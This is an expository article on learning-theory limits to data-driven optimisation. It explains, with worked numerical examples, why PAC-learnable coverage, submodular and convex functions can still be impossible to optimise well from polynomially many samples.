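# Limits on making good decisions from learned models: how many samples are needed and how small errors do harm

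## Prediction guarantees and decision guarantees

Data-driven optimisation uses recorded data to choose among options when nobody can write down the function that gives each option its value. An analyst usually fits a model to past observations to predict the value of any option, then uses a search procedure to look for the option with the best predicted value. Researchers call the fitted model a surrogate because it stands in for the unknown objective function. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists drug discovery, material design and chip design among the problems people want to solve this way.

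Learning theory covers how much data an accurate prediction needs, and optimisation theory covers how much work it takes to find the best option when the objective is already available. Theorems from the mid-2010s onwards show that, for some quite ordinary classes of objective, an analyst can have enough data for good predictions but not for good decisions, even when good options are easy to find once the objective is known. Related theorems show that a small error in every evaluation can prevent any feasible search from finding a near-optimal option.

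*The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) illustrates the two-step method with two examples. In routing, the analyst represents the roads as a graph, observes traffic, fits a travel time to each road and computes the shortest path using the fitted times. In influence maximisation, the graph is a social network, and the weight on a link is the likelihood that one person forwards information to another. The analyst watches information spread, fits the weights, and then picks the k people from whom a message should reach the most others. Both procedures are sensible, but neither obviously guarantees the quality of the final choice.

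In the abstract of a Microsoft Research talk, *Some Limitations and Possibilities Toward Data-Driven Optimization*, Yaron Singer, a computer scientist then at Harvard, asked how guarantees on predictions translate to guarantees on decisions. He identified two separate problems. One is that existing notions of learnability sometimes don't ensure a good outcome, even with a large data set. The other is that the estimation errors introduced by learning are sometimes enough to spoil the result.

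Part of the difficulty is that a learner has to do well on fresh inputs that resemble the training data, whereas an optimiser may select any option, including one unlike anything on record. Balkanski and colleagues observe that matching the best option in the data is trivial, because one can select the recorded option with the highest value. The hope is to find a better option than any on record, such as a group of influential people who never started a cascade together.

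### Objectives, constraints and approximation

The theorems concern two kinds of decision. In the first, a decision is a set S chosen from n elements, such as people, sensors or product features, and f(S) is the value of the set. In the second, a decision is a list x of n numbers, often all between 0 and 1. In both cases, n is the dimension of the problem.

A function of n numbers is convex if, for any two points x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

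f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(y).

The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points, so it is shaped like a bowl, possibly with flat parts. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, which is why algorithms can minimise convex functions efficiently to any precision. A concave function is a convex one turned upside down, so it can be maximised just as efficiently.

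Submodularity expresses diminishing returns. A function of sets is submodular if, whenever S lies inside T and the element a is in neither,

f(S ∪ {a}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {a}) − f(T).

*Submodular Functions* (Balcan and Harvey, 2010) gives the price of a house as an example. An extra bedroom or a new kitchen raises the price, but by less when the house already has many attractive features. A submodular function is also monotone if adding an element never lowers its value.

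Coverage functions are a particularly well-behaved kind of submodular function. Each element covers certain items, each item has a weight, and the value of a set is the total weight of the items that at least one of its elements covers. Suppose sensor A watches rooms 1 and 2, sensor B watches rooms 2 and 3, and each room has weight 1. Either sensor alone is worth 2 and the pair is worth 3, so B adds 2 to the empty set but only 1 to a set that already contains A. Influence maximisation generalises the problem of choosing sensors to maximise coverage, with people in place of sensors.

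For a monotone function, the full set is always best. The problem becomes nontrivial under a size constraint of at most k elements.

Exact optimisation is often infeasible, so theorists measure how close a decision comes to the best. For maximisation they usually state a multiplicative guarantee, meaning that the decision has at least α times the best possible value, for some α of at most 1. A greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the element with the largest immediate gain, achieves α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, for monotone submodular functions under a size constraint, provided it can look up true values. A multiplicative guarantee is less useful for minimisation because the minimum may be zero, and since any multiple of zero is zero, only an exact solution would then meet the guarantee. Balkanski and Singer's *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples* therefore uses an additive guarantee,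 which means that the decision's value exceeds the minimum by at most α. The paper scales all values to lie between 0 and 1, so an additive error of 1/2 is half the range.

The last terms to define, polynomial and exponential, describe how the samples or computation a problem needs grow with n. Polynomial growth is bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n³, while exponential growth is like that of 2ⁿ. At n = 10, n³ is 1,000 and 2ⁿ is 1,024. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Theorists treat polynomial growth as feasible and exponential growth as infeasible. This convention is about large n, so a problem with an exponential lower bound may still be solvable when it has only a dozen variables.

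### What it means to learn a function

Leslie Valiant proposed learning theory's standard definition of learning in 1984. Researchers now call it "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. It originally covered only functions with yes-or-no values. A learner receives random inputs from a distribution D, together with their true labels. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random sample, it must output a predictor that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. A class of functions is PAC learnable if the number of samples required is polynomial in the input size n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

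Objectives in optimisation have numerical values, and exact agreement is then a harsh standard. The common remedy is to bound the average absolute error. Writing f for the truth and g for the surrogate, the requirement becomes

E|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε, for x from D,

again with probability at least 1 − δ. Feldman and Vondrák (2013), in *Optimal Bounds on Approximation of Submodular and XOS Functions by Juntas*, note that this generalises the original definition. When the only values are 0 and 1, the absolute error equals 1 wherever g and f disagree, so its average is simply the frequency of disagreement.

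An average hides something, however. A mean error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 0.01 everywhere, and equally with perfect predictions on 99 per cent of inputs and an error of 1 on the rest. Balcan and Harvey raised this objection to average losses and proposed a different standard, "probably mostly approximately correct", or PMAC. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the learner's output must satisfy

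Pr[g(S) ≤ f(S) ≤ α·g(S)] ≥ 1 − ε, for S from D,

where α is at least 1. The factor α controls the size of the errors and ε controls how many inputs may escape the limit altogether. Setting α = 1 restores exact prediction on most inputs. (Some later papers put the factor on the other side and take it to be at most 1, so that "(1 − ε)-PMAC learnable" describes a surrogate that is nearly exact on most inputs.)

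Coverage functions can be PMAC-learned to within a factor arbitrarily close to 1 under any distribution. Monotone submodular functions in general are far harder to learn. Balcan and Harvey give an algorithm that achieves a factor of order √n, and they prove that no algorithm using polynomially many examples can do better than roughly n^(1/3) on every distribution. Their proof constructs a family of superpolynomially many sets in which each set's value can be high or low, independently of the others, without violating submodularity. Even a learner that knows the values of all but one of these sets cannot tell whether the last value is high or low, and the two possibilities differ by a factor of about n^(1/3).

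It would be unsurprising if objectives like these were hard to optimise from data, since they are also hard to predict. Coverage functions are more instructive because they are easy to predict, yet no method can maximise them under a size constraint to within any constant factor from polynomially many samples.

### Average error and error everywhere

Both definitions allow the surrogate to be badly wrong on a few inputs. A small example shows why these errors matter to a decision maker.

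Take 10,000 options, of which 9,999 are truly worth 0.5 and one is worth 0. Let the surrogate be off by 0.01 on each of the 9,999, and let it put the remaining option at 1. The mean absolute error is

(9,999 × 0.01 + 1) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0101,

which is about one per cent of the range. The surrogate is within 0.01 of the truth on 99.99 per cent of the options. But no ordinary option has a predicted value above 0.51, so a search for the highest prediction returns the one option worth nothing. Somebody who ignored the model and picked at random would almost certainly have obtained 0.5.

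Ordinary validation is unlikely to reveal the fault. A test set of 1,000 options, chosen uniformly at random with replacement, misses the bad one about 90 per cent of the time, and the measured mean error is then 0.01. The optimiser selects the bad option every time because it looks for the highest prediction, which may reflect a good option or a large overestimate.

According to Qian and colleagues, the weakness of PAC learnability is that a model can be accurate on average but inaccurate near the optimum. This is one way to fail, because the best option will not be chosen if the model underrates it. The example shows that an overestimate far from the optimum does just as much damage.

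A small enough average error guarantees that every individual error is small. If N options are equally likely and the mean error is ε, no single error can exceed Nε, so a mean error of e/N keeps every error at or below e. This may be practical for 10,000 options. But when the options are the subsets of n elements, N is 2ⁿ, and a PAC guarantee allows the number of samples to grow polynomially in 1/ε, which here means exponentially in n. This approach is therefore impractical when n is large, though the calculation doesn't rule out better methods for particular classes of function.

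Suppose now that the surrogate really is accurate everywhere, so that |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ e for every option x. Let x* be the truly best option, and let x̂ be the option that maximises g exactly. Then

f(x̂) ≥ g(x̂) − e ≥ g(x*) − e ≥ f(x*) − 2e.

The first inequality holds because g overstates the value of x̂ by at most e. The second holds because x̂ has the highest predicted value. The third holds because g understates the value of x* by at most e. The chosen option is therefore within 2e of the best, in any dimension and for any function. If the search stops at an option whose predicted value is s below the maximum of g, the same argument gives a bound of 2e + s.

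The constant 2 cannot be improved. With e = 0.1, a model may predict 0.5 for two options worth 0.6 and 0.4, and an optimiser that picks the worse one loses 0.2, or 2e. If f is nonnegative and errors are proportional to the value, so that g(x) lies between (1 − ε)f(x) and (1 + ε)f(x), the same three steps guarantee an option worth at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) of the best value. At ε = 0.1 this is about 82 per cent.

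The proof requires only that g not overstate the value of x̂ by much or understate the value of x* by much. Accuracy on every option guarantees both conditions without knowing in advance which options they concern, so it is sufficient for a good decision but not necessary. Balkanski and colleagues give the example of functions in which a set is worth as much as its single best element. Samples can fail to determine such a function on every set, but with enough samples, at least one recorded set will very probably contain the best element. The recorded set with the highest value is then an optimal decision.

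### Samples, queries and computation

The 2e bound assumes that the surrogate is accurate everywhere and can be maximised exactly. Each assumption can be hard to meet, and the impossibility theorems differ in which of these difficulties they concern.

Sample complexity is the number of data points an algorithm needs. In optimisation from samples, the algorithm receives a fixed collection of inputs drawn from some distribution, with the objective's true value at each, and must commit to a decision without any more information about the objective. Balkanski and colleagues define success for algorithms that are "not necessarily polynomial time", so their lower bounds hold however much computation the algorithm uses. If two objectives agree on every sampled input but have different best decisions, no computation on those samples can tell them apart. In *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex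 Function*, Balkanski and Singer (2017) prove a lower bound that is exponential in the dimension for convex functions that are PAC learnable.

Query complexity counts the queries an algorithm makes to a value oracle, which returns the objective's value at any requested input. Queries are more powerful than samples because the algorithm chooses each input and can use earlier answers to do so. For example, an algorithm can exactly reconstruct any coverage function over polynomially many items from polynomially many adaptive queries, but polynomially many random samples are not enough to make even a roughly good decision. An impossibility result for samples therefore does not apply to a decision maker who can run well-chosen experiments.

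Computational complexity measures how many steps a calculation takes when all the relevant information is already available. Maximising a monotone submodular function under a size constraint is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Checking every set would work, but there are more than 10⁸⁴ ways to choose 50 elements from 1,000. Learning can also make the computation harder. Balkanski and Singer point out that a surrogate may approximate a submodular function arbitrarily well without being submodular itself, and may then be intractable to minimise even though the true function is not. In that case the 2e bound still holds but doesn't help in practice, because nobody can carry out the exact optimisation it assumes.

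Unlimited computing power removes the computational bounds on an optimiser but not the sample bounds. Whether it removes the query bounds depends on what the oracle is. If each answer requires a clinical trial or a week of traffic, computing power cannot replace it. If the oracle is the surrogate itself, stored on a machine, each query is just a calculation. Over a finite set of options, an unlimited optimiser could then evaluate the surrogate at every option, take the best, and get the 2e guarantee. In *Information-theoretic lower bounds for convex optimization with erroneous oracles*, Singer and Vondrák consider oracles whose every answer may be slightly wrong, and show that fewer than exponentially many queries can be useless. When the oracle is a learned model, their theorems therefore limit what any realistic computer can find in the model, but do not show that the model lacks the information.

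## Maximising a learnable function from samples

The formal definition of optimisation from samples, due to Balkanski and colleagues, fixes a class F of functions on the subsets of n elements, a constraint such as "at most k elements", and a distribution D over subsets. For a number α between 0 and 1, the class is α-optimisable from samples over D if one algorithm succeeds for every f in F and every δ > 0. The algorithm receives independent draws S₁, …, S_t from D with their exact values f(S₁), …, f(S_t), where t is polynomial in n and 1/δ. It must return a feasible set S such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draws,

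E[f(S)] ≥ α · max{f(T) : T feasible}.

The expectation averages over any random choices the algorithm makes. The algorithm may depend on F and D, and its computing time is unlimited.

The definition fixes one distribution D because no algorithm could succeed on every distribution. If D always returns the empty set, for example, the samples give no information about any other set. A PAC learner then only has to predict the value of the empty set, but an optimiser still has to find a good set. A positive result therefore shows that some algorithm works on a particular distribution, while an impossibility result is most informative when it covers every distribution, including those most helpful to the optimiser. The algorithm's output is compared with the best feasible set, whether or not it was sampled, because matching the best sampled set is trivial, as noted earlier.

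An impossibility result that holds for every distribution also covers experiments planned in advance. Suppose that, before seeing any values, an analyst lists polynomially many sets to test. Repeated random draws from the list soon produce every set on it, so an algorithm that succeeded with the list would also succeed with samples from the uniform distribution over the list. Only queries that depend on earlier answers fall outside the result.

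### Coverage functions are easy to learn and easy to maximise

*Sketching Valuation Functions* (Badanidiyuru, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) provides the evidence that coverage functions are learnable. A sketch describes a function in polynomially many bits and gives every set a value within a fixed factor of the true one. The paper constructs a sketch of any coverage function by sampling items from the universe and reweighting them. This sketch is accurate to within a factor 1 + γ, and its length is polynomial in n and 1/γ.

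A counting argument turns sketches into a learning method. If the description has B bits, there are at most 2^B candidate sketches. The learner discards every candidate that misses the factor on some sample and returns any survivor. A candidate that misses the factor on more than a fraction ε of inputs survives m samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most 2^B · e^(−εm), and this falls below δ once m exceeds

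(B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

That number is polynomial because B is. The true function's own sketch always survives, so the learner has something to return.

This sketch is accurate on every set, so maximising it exactly would give at least 1/(1 + γ) of the best value. Every coverage function therefore has an accurate surrogate among the candidates that fit the data, but the learner cannot tell from the samples which candidate it is.

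Going through 2^B candidates takes exponential time, and Badanidiyuru and colleagues do not claim to have an efficient method. *Learning Coverage Functions and Private Release of Marginals* (Feldman and Kothari, 2013) shows that the computing time depends on the distribution of the samples. Over arbitrary distributions, learning coverage functions is at least as hard as learning disjoint DNF, a class of logical formulas for which the best known algorithm takes time exponential in roughly n^(1/3). For uniformly random subsets, the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm, and the number of examples it needs grows only with log n. It also shows that, under the uniform distribution, a coverage function with values between 0 and 1 is within average error ε of one that depends on only O(1/ε²) elements, however large n is. A surrogate can therefore predict well on average while leaving out nearly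 every element, and it then gives no way to choose among the elements left out.

Coverage functions are also easy to maximise with a value oracle, because the greedy algorithm's 1 − 1/e guarantee applies to them.

### The impossibility theorem

Despite these two facts, Balkanski and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a constant approximation ratio from polynomially many samples, whatever the distribution. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2015, at the STOC theory conference in 2017 and in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2022.

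The theorem has two quantitative forms. If the universe of items may be exponentially large, coverage functions are not n^(−1/5+ε)-optimisable from samples for any constant ε > 0. If the number of items is polynomial in n, the bound on the ratio is 2^(−Ω(√(log n))), where Ω(√(log n)) means at least a constant times √(log n) for large n. This second bound eventually falls below any constant, but more slowly than any fixed power of 1/n. The proof gives a constant close to 1/2 in the exponent, and with base-2 logarithms, 2^(−√(log n)/2) equals 1/4 at n = 65,536 and 1/32 at n = 2¹⁰⁰.

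Qian and colleagues print the second bound with √n where the original has √(log n). That cannot be right, because the original work also contains an algorithm, described below, that achieves a ratio of about n^(−1/4) for every monotone submodular function on a suitable distribution. At n = 10,000, the algorithm's ratio is about 0.1, while the misprinted bound, 2^(−√n), is about 10^(−30). *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2020) restates the theorem with √(log n).

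### Two functions that agree on small sets

In the proof, one valuable group of elements looks just like many other groups in the data. This construction requires two coverage functions that have equal values on small sets and very different values on large ones.

This task is easier for general submodular functions. One function can be the number of elements in a set, and the other can be that number capped at log n. The two agree on every set of at most log n elements. Coverage functions cannot flatten so abruptly. If every pair of elements is worth the sum of its separate values, then no item belongs to two elements, and the function is additive on sets of every size. Any overlap that limits the value of a large set must therefore already appear in pairs, so the good function needs some overlap as well.

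The building blocks are the functions

C_p(y) = p(1 − (1 − 1/p)^y),

where y is the number of chosen elements and p is a positive integer. C_p describes a pool of items with total weight p, in which each element covers a fraction 1/p of the weight and the elements overlap as if each had picked its items independently. One element is always worth 1. More elements add less and less, and the total never exceeds p. With p = 1, all elements cover the same item, so C₁(y) = 1 for every y ≥ 1. With p = 2, C₂(y) takes the values 1, 1.5 and 1.75 for one, two and three elements.

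The good function is G(y) = y + C₁(y), and the bad function is B(y) = 2C₂(y). Each element in the good group covers its own item of weight 1 and one item of weight 1 that the whole group shares. Each element in the bad group covers half of a pool of weight 4.

| Elements chosen (y) | Good: y + C₁(y) | Bad: 2C₂(y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.996 |

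Someone who sees the values of only one or two elements from a group cannot tell whether the group is good or bad. With ten elements, the good group is worth nearly three times as much as the bad one, and the ratio keeps rising as elements are added because the bad group is never worth more than 4.

The coefficients come from a pair of linear equations. The aim is to find x₁ and x₂ such that x₁C₁(y) + x₂C₂(y) = y at y = 1 and y = 2, which requires

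x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + 1.5x₂ = 2.

The solution is x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 2. A coverage function cannot have negative weights, so we move the negative term to the other side of the equation, where it becomes the C₁(y) term in the good function.

Adding C₃ extends the agreement to three elements. The coefficients are then 1/2, −4 and 9/2, which gives G(y) = y + 4C₂(y) and B(y) = ½C₁(y) + (9/2)C₃(y). Both functions take the values 5, 8 and 10 for one, two and three elements. They first differ at four elements, where G is 11.5 and B is about 11.33. The drawback of the longer agreement is that the bad function B now levels off at 14 instead of 4.

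The full proof extends the agreement to ℓ = log log n elements by solving ℓ equations in ℓ unknowns. The values of p are chosen one at a time so that the equations always have a solution. Each new p must avoid the roots of a non-zero polynomial of degree ℓ, which has at most ℓ roots, so a suitable integer is always close by. A bound on determinants then shows that no coefficient exceeds ℓ^(O(ℓ⁴)). The bad function therefore flattens out at a level that, for very large n, is smaller than any fixed power of n. The good function is always at least y.

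### Hiding the good group

The construction divides the n elements at random into r parts T₁, …, T_r of k elements each and a large remainder M. One part, T_i, is good and follows G, while the other r − 1 are bad and follow B. The constraint allows k elements, so an optimiser that knew i could choose all of T_i.

Agreement on small sets is not enough, because D might produce large sets, and a large sample would contain many elements of every part. The elements of M, called masks, deal with this. Cut every item into s equal slices, numbered 1 to s. Each mask has a random slice number and covers that slice of every item, whichever part the item belongs to. Let m be the fraction of slice numbers that appear among the masks in S, let W be the total weight of all items, and let y_j be the number of elements of T_j in S. The objective is then

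f_i(S) = (1 − m) · [G(y_i) + Σ_{j≠i} B(y_j)] + m · W.

This is still a coverage function, since the masks cover parts of the same items as the good and bad elements. Once a set contains at least one mask with each slice number, its value is W regardless of its other elements.

A numerical example uses the small functions above with n = 10¹⁰, k = 10,000, r = 100 and s = 1,000,000. The good part is worth 10,001 and each bad part is worth 4, so W is 10,001 + 99 × 4 = 10,397. The hundred parts together contain only a million elements, and all the other elements are masks.

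The proof relies on four properties.

1. For sets with fewer than about s elements, the value almost certainly does not depend on which part is good. A random set of 10,000 elements contains on average 0.01 elements from any given part, and the choice of i affects the value only if some part contributes at least three.

2. For sets with many more than s elements, the masks almost certainly cover everything, so the value is W and again does not depend on i.

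3. The good part is worth far more than any feasible set of bad elements or masks. In the example, all the bad elements together are worth at most 396, and 10,000 masks cover at most one per cent of W, or about 104.

4. G is nearly linear, so a fraction 1/r of the good part is worth about 1/r of the whole. A hundred good elements are worth 101.

The first property is only approximately true in the example. About one in 60,000 random sets of 10,000 elements has three elements from the same part, so a large data set would contain some informative samples. With agreement up to three elements, an informative sample needs four elements from the same part, and only about one sample in 24 million has them. With agreement up to log log n elements, the frequency of informative samples falls below the inverse of every polynomial in n as n grows, so polynomially many samples are no longer enough to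 find an informative one.

### From samples that look alike to a bad decision

The first two properties apply to a fixed set S and a random partition, but the theorem concerns samples from a fixed distribution D. The proof connects the two by changing the order of averaging. For any fixed set S, the value of S does not depend on i under almost every partition. This is also true on average when S is drawn from D, so there is at least one partition under which the value of almost every set drawn from D does not depend on i. With that partition fixed, the exceptional sets are so rare that, with high probability, none of the polynomially many samples is one of them.

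The algorithm now has the same data whichever part is good, though it may know the partition. In the small example, two elements from the same part are worth 3 together and two from different parts are worth 4, so enough samples could show which elements belong together, but not which part is good.

Suppose, then, that i is uniformly random. The algorithm's output S is independent of i, and since S has at most k elements, it contains on average at most k/r elements of the good part. By the third and fourth properties, the expected value of S is at most roughly

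G(k/r) + (all the bad elements) + (k masks).

In the example this is 101 + 396 + 104 = 601, about six per cent of the best set's value, which is more than 10,000. Since this holds on average over i, the algorithm does this badly or worse for at least one i.

The same argument shows how the two-step method fails. A learner that guesses the wrong part and outputs f_j instead of f_i has a nearly perfect surrogate on the distribution D, because the two functions agree on almost every set drawn from D. The best decision under f_j takes almost all of its elements from T_j and one or two from each other part. Its predicted value is 10,100, but its true value is at most about 300. Prediction is even easier if D is uniform over all subsets, because nearly every sample then contains about five billion masks and is worth exactly 10,397. A constant prediction is right almost every time, but it doesn't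 help in choosing 10,000 elements.

A value oracle removes the difficulty. The greedy algorithm first takes one element from each part, gaining 2 each time. After that, the largest gain is 1. Every further element of the good part adds 1, but in a bad part only the second element does, and the third adds 0.5. The algorithm therefore goes on to add good elements and reaches 10,100, the best possible value. It succeeds because it can query the value of adding a third element from a part after taking two, which random samples almost never show.

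The exponent 1/5 comes from balancing three ways an optimiser might do well without knowing i. Spreading the choice evenly over the parts gives about 1/r of the best value. Ignoring smaller factors, the bad parts together give about r/k of it, and k masks give about k/s. These three fractions are equal when k = r² and s = r³. Sets of up to about s elements must also contain few elements from any one part, which requires sk to be no more than about n. Since sk = r⁵, taking r⁵ ≈ n makes each fraction about n^(−1/5). The numerical example follows this pattern.

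The universe in this version is exponentially large, because C_p has an item for every subset of a part. A second version uses polynomially many items, which is possible because the overlaps only have to look random in groups of up to ℓ elements. It indexes the items by polynomials of degree below ℓ over the integers modulo a prime near k, and each polynomial's values determine which elements cover its item. This takes at most about k^ℓ items. To keep that number polynomial, the second version reduces k to 2^(√(log n)) and r to the square root of that, which is why the second bound is so much weaker than the first.

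The theorem holds for large n, and the proof gives little idea of how large n must be. If we take the constant in the bound ℓ^(O(ℓ⁴)) to be 1, the bound on the bad function's level stays above n^(1/5) until n has more than four million binary digits. The bound is crude, as the levels of 4 and 14 in the small cases suggest, and a fixed ℓ is enough when the number of samples is a fixed power of n. Even so, the theorem gives no failure rate for a problem with a thousand elements. It also concerns the worst function in the class. For any D, almost every partition in the construction makes the algorithm fail, but the proof does not imply that coverage functions in practice contain such hidden groups.

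### Monotone submodular functions in general

For the wider class of monotone submodular functions, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer determine the best achievable ratio almost exactly. It is about n^(−1/4).

The upper limit uses the same arrangement of parts and masks, with the simpler pair of functions mentioned earlier. Good elements count without limit, while the bad elements together contribute at most log n. This shared cap lowers the bad elements' worth from r/k of the best value to about 1/k. The three fractions 1/r, 1/k and k/s are equal when k = r and s = r². Because the cap is shared, a sample must contain few elements from all the parts combined, so s · rk can be at most about n. Substituting for k and s gives r⁴ ≈ n. Therefore, for any constant ε > 0, no algorithm can achieve n^(−1/4+ε) on any distribution.

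The matching algorithm works directly from the samples, without fitting a surrogate. Each sample is a uniformly random set whose size is chosen at random from k, √n and √n + 1. For each element, the algorithm takes the average value of samples of size √n + 1 that contain it and subtracts the average value of samples of size √n that don't. The difference estimates how much the element adds to a random set of √n others. The algorithm then sorts the elements into about 3 log n groups, with estimates in each group differing by at most a factor of two. It tosses a coin and returns either the best sampled set of size k or k random elements from a random group (or the whole group if it has fewer than k).

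To see why this works, suppose first that a random set of √n elements is worth at least a quarter of the best value. By diminishing returns, a random set of k elements, with k below √n, is then worth at least k/(4√n) of the best value, which is at least n^(−1/4)/4 when k is at least n^(1/4). The best sampled set is also worth at least 1/k of the best value, because with enough samples some sampled set of size k will very probably contain the most valuable single element. This second bound is at least n^(−1/4) when k is smaller than n^(1/4).

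Now suppose that random sets of √n elements are worth less than that. The elements of the best set must then add a lot to a random set, so their estimates are high. One of the groups with high estimates therefore contains a substantial share of the best value. If that group has q elements, k random ones among them are worth at least about q/(4k√n) of the best value, because each adds a lot. They are also worth at least about k/q of it, up to a logarithmic factor, because they make up that fraction of the group. For any q, the larger of these two bounds is at least of order n^(−1/4). The algorithm has to guess which case applies and which group to use, which weakens the guarantee by another logarithmic factor.

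This algorithm also works for coverage functions, since they are monotone and submodular. For coverage functions with unrestricted universes, the best ratio on the most favourable distribution therefore lies between about n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/5). For universes of polynomial size, these results leave open a much wider range, from about n^(−1/4) to 2^(−Ω(√(log n))).

Some narrower classes allow much better ratios. For monotone submodular functions, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2016), in *The Power of Optimization from Samples*, obtain a ratio of (1 − c)/(1 + c − c²) from uniformly random feasible sets, where the curvature c measures how far the function is from additive. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) cites this guarantee alongside the coverage theorem in analysing how to select training data.

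### Why more computing does not help

All r possible objectives in the construction give the same values on the samples. So if every part was equally likely to be good at the start, every part is still equally likely to be good after sampling. This is true even with unlimited computing, which would let an algorithm list all r objectives and maximise each of them exactly. A larger model class, a better fitting procedure or a more thorough search would not identify the good part either.

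More informative samples can overcome this impossibility. Chen and colleagues attribute it to samples that give only the total covered and nothing about the structure of the coverage function. They consider data that list the covered items, such as a record of which tasks each group of crowd-workers completed. In the small example, two good elements overlap in one shared item and two bad elements overlap in many small ones. The total weight is 1 in both cases, but the lists of covered items differ. They show that, under three conditions on the sampling distribution, such data allow a ratio of 1/2 with unlimited computing and (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 0.32, in polynomial time.

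## Minimising convex and submodular functions from samples

With a value oracle, which returns the function's value at any chosen input, polynomial-time algorithms can find an exact minimum of any submodular function when every set is allowed, and can approximate the minimum of a convex function to any desired accuracy. Computational hardness therefore can't explain a failure to minimise these functions from samples. It might contribute to the failure to maximise coverage functions from samples, since exact maximisation is NP-hard even with a value oracle.

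Samples are not enough for unconstrained submodular minimisation in general, but Balkanski and Singer give another reason why unconstrained problems looked promising, which is that some can be solved or approximated without data. To maximise a nonnegative submodular function over all sets, one can toss a fair coin to decide whether to include each element, and the expected value is at least a quarter of the maximum. If a submodular function has the same value on every set and its complement, the empty set and the full set both minimise it.

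### An error of one half

Balkanski and Singer consider convex functions that take n numbers between 0 and 1 and return a value in the same range. They prove that any non-trivial approximation to the minimum requires a number of samples exponential in n, even when the function is PAC learnable. Qian and colleagues restate the bound as an additive error of 1/2 − o(1), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

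The number 1/2 marks what anyone can achieve without data. Let x* be a minimiser and let c be the centre of the cube, where every coordinate is 1/2. The point 1 − x*, which replaces each coordinate by one minus itself, also lies in the cube, and c is halfway between the two. By convexity,

f(c) ≤ ½f(x*) + ½f(1 − x*) ≤ f(x*) + ½.

The centre is therefore never more than 1/2 worse than the best point. For the worst functions in the class, a data set of any feasible size allows almost no improvement on this guarantee.

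Submodular functions have the same limit, with complements in place of reflections. Write N for the full set and S for a minimiser. By diminishing returns, adding all the elements outside S to the empty set raises the value by at least as much as adding them to S does:

f(N∖S) − f(∅) ≥ f(N) − f(S).

Balkanski and Singer's trivial algorithm returns ∅ or N, each with probability 1/2. Rearranging the inequality shows that its expected value is

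½f(∅) + ½f(N) ≤ ½f(S) + ½f(N∖S) ≤ f(S) + ½.

A constraint can rule out these shortcuts, and the error can then approach the whole range. The first version of Balkanski and colleagues' paper on optimisation from samples contains such a case for uniformly random feasible points. Suppose there are a million coordinates and their sum may not exceed 100, which excludes the centre of the cube. Among 20,000 known coordinates, 100 unknown ones are good. The objective is

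f(x) = 1 − (good + min(other, 4)) / 104,

where "good" is the sum of the good coordinates and "other" is the sum of the remaining 19,900. This function is convex. In a random feasible point, the 20,000 coordinates add up to about 2, so the limit of 4 has no effect and the value is the same whichever 100 are good. Setting the good coordinates to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a value of 0.04. Someone who doesn't know which they are can put on average at most 0.5 of the available 100 on good coordinates, so the expected value is at least 0.95. As n grows, the loss in the general version of this construction approaches 1.

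### Fifty coordinates and a billion samples

A smaller example shows how two convex functions can look the same in the data and still lead to different decisions. Let x have 50 coordinates, each between 0 and 1. Let f(x) be the largest coordinate of x, and let g(x) be the larger of f(x) and 1/2 − x₁. Both functions are convex because each is a maximum of linear functions. Since 1/2 − x₁ never exceeds 1/2, f and g are equal whenever at least one coordinate is 1/2 or more. They can differ only when all 50 coordinates are below 1/2, which has probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 in 10¹⁶, for a uniformly random point. A billion samples have less than one chance in a million of including such a point.

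The minimum of f is 0, at the origin. The value of g at the origin is 1/2, and its minimum is 1/4, which it reaches when x₁ = 1/4 and the other coordinates are 0. An analyst who can't tell f from g must still choose x₁. If x₁ is at least 1/8 and the true function is f, the value at the chosen point is at least 1/8 above the minimum. If x₁ is less than 1/8 and the true function is g, then g(x) is more than 3/8, which is also at least 1/8 above the minimum. A learner that outputs f when the truth is g still predicts well, with a mean absolute error of at most 2⁻⁵¹.

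Balkanski and Singer prove strong lower bounds even for Lipschitz functions and strongly convex functions, and Qian and colleagues describe the impossibility as holding under both assumptions. A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, which rules out sudden drops. It is μ-strongly convex if it remains convex after subtracting (μ/2)‖x‖², which rules out flat regions.

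The example helps to explain why. Both f and g are already Lipschitz with constant 1. This guarantees that every point within distance 1/2 of the minimiser has a value within 1/2 of the minimum. But in 50 dimensions, a ball of radius 1/2 takes up less than 2 parts in 10²⁸ of the cube, so random samples almost never land in it. Adding ‖x‖²/50 to each function and halving the result makes them strongly convex as well. They still agree outside the small corner, and the analyst still loses at least 0.06 on one of them. The strong convexity parameter μ has to be small here in any case, because the cube's diagonal has length √n, and a function whose values stay between 0 and 1 along it can have a μ of at most 8/n.

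A single sample at the origin would distinguish f from g, because one function is 0 there and the other is 1/2, so a better sampling distribution solves the problem in this example. One reviewer of Balkanski and Singer's submodular paper did not find it very surprising that learning fails to guarantee minimisation, since there may be no samples near the optimum. But the theorems also cover distributions designed specifically to find the minimum, and proving the result for these takes a more careful construction.

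### Hiding the minimum from every distribution

Balkanski and Singer begin their submodular proof with a family of functions that works only for uniform sampling. In an example with n = 10,000 elements, 100 are good. A set S has the value 1/2 + |S|/20,000 unless it contains all 100 good elements. In that case, its value is the number of its other elements divided by 20,000, so the set of good elements alone has the value 0.

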